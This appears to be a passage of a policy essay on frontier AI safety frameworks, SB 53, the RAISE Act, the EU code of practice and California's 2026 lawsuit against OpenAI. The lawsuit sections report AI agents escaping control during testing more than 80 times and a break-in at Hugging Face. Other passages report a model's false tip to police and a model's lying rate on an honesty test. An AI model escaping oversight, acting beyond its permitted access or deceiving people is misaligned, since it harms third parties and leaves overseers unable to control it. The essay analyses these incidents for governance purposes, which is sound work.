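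A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) A score this close to the limit could mean that xAI improved the model only as far as the rule required, but a single score could easily be due to chance.

xAI's apparent lapse was easy to spot because its promise included a number, while OpenAI and Google could argue about what their promises meant. Companies that make precise promises may therefore look less reliable than companies that make vague ones, even if both behave equally well.

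We can't use these cases to estimate how often companies break their frameworks. The Midas Project looks for violations, and Gallagher doesn't say how many releases followed the rules. To estimate the rate properly, an auditor would need to check a full year of releases against the frameworks in force at the time.

Nobody appears to have published such an audit in 2026. METR's review of Anthropic that autumn measured how fast the company was developing AI, and OpenAI's new evaluators have narrower tasks. Gallagher says a new institute, AVERI, is starting to build the capacity for audits. But she doubts audits alone would solve the problem, since a company that has written itself an undemanding framework can easily pass.

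### How a promise becomes a legal duty

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework to repeat its biology tests every 30 days. The law doesn't mention biology tests or a 30-day schedule, but once the promise is in the framework, the state can fine the company for breaking it.

According to the law firm O'Melveny, a company must publish a framework if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, which may be one reason OpenAI wrote a separate document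 for legal purposes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them. In both states, the companies still decide most of what goes into the frameworks.

The European Union's code of practice is more specific about what frameworks must contain. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that the model in question hasn't reached. OpenAI, which has signed the code, designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, so that document has no cybersecurity level that Astra hasn't reached. OpenAI's separate governance framework may provide one.

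OpenAI proposed in a letter to California's governor that the state treat a developer as compliant if it has signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would spare companies from satisfying overlapping sets of rules. It would also make it harder for California to enforce a promise that appears only in a company's own framework.

California has obtained other safety commitments by bargaining. When OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spent a year and a half investigating its plans. His office secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety, according to its statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Unlike the signatories in Seoul, OpenAI was negotiating with an official who could obstruct a change it wanted.

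### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, but the case doesn't appear to depend on SB 53. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested its models. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to other people's computer systems and would still apply if OpenAI had never promised anything.

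The state would have to show that OpenAI broke its framework under SB 53, but the unfair competition law lets it argue that OpenAI misled people, wherever the misleading statements appeared. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Those policies could include the Preparedness Framework, but the phrase could also cover ordinary security procedures.

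The penalties don't explain the choice of law. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. But the state could count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Those measures could cost OpenAI far more.

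SB 53 may also have been a poor fit for the case. The break-in didn't kill anyone, and frameworks barely covered agents escaping during tests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta as blaming an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. A company with that kind of culture could still follow its framework fully.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

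Four campaign groups have prepared a similar case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving several companies' models, such as a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It also relies on the unfair competition law, so developers with quite different frameworks face the same kind of claim.

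### Does legal risk make companies promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easier to keep. Heron's developer could face much lower legal risk if it replaced "we will repeat the tests every 30 days" with "we will test regularly".

Gallagher thinks Anthropic has done something like this. Anthropic supported SB 53, but just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed commitments remained in the RSP, which she says the law doesn't enforce.

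This is the best evidence that legal risk weakens promises, because the same company covered the same subject in two documents and was vaguer in the one with legal force. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as keeping the RSP easy to revise. METR's *Published company policies* dates five of the RSP's nine versions to February 2026 or later. But a company that wants to revise its policy freely is also trying to avoid being held to it.

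Legal risk is a much weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. By February 2026, Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, so he started well before California passed SB 53. And if Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into another document, the law gave it little reason to remove the promise from the RSP.

Gallagher complains that a $1 million fine won't deter a company worth $730 billion, and she is probably right. But a fine that small also shouldn't frighten a company into weakening its promises. If Heron's developer thought it had a one-in-ten chance of missing a 30-day deadline, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 per deadline, which is trivial compared with the revenue from a frontier model. Companies have more reason to fear court orders, claims on their profits and the publicity of an official finding against them.

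The lawsuits could therefore make companies more cautious about what they say than SB 53 has. A thinner framework wouldn't protect a company from a claim that it had made misleading statements if its blog posts were still full of assurances. Its lawyers might want to cut those assurances too, which would leave outsiders knowing less about its safety work. Or the lawyers might tell managers to make sure the assurances were true.

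The effect probably also differs between companies. SB 53 gives careful developers a reason to promise less but forces reluctant ones to publish something, so the best frameworks could get worse while the average improves. Researchers could test this by comparing each company's legally required framework with its voluntary one, clause by clause, starting with OpenAI's two.

Companies would have less opportunity to weaken their rules if somebody else wrote them. Gallagher's model is American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, under which the government would set the goals and license private bodies to work out how to meet them. The policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of detail an advantage, because AI changes too quickly for lawmakers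 to know which standards are best. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write the technical standards, though the kind of body she wants doesn't exist yet.

The state laws may not last. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress followed that recommendation, developers in the United States could again decide whether to publish a framework.
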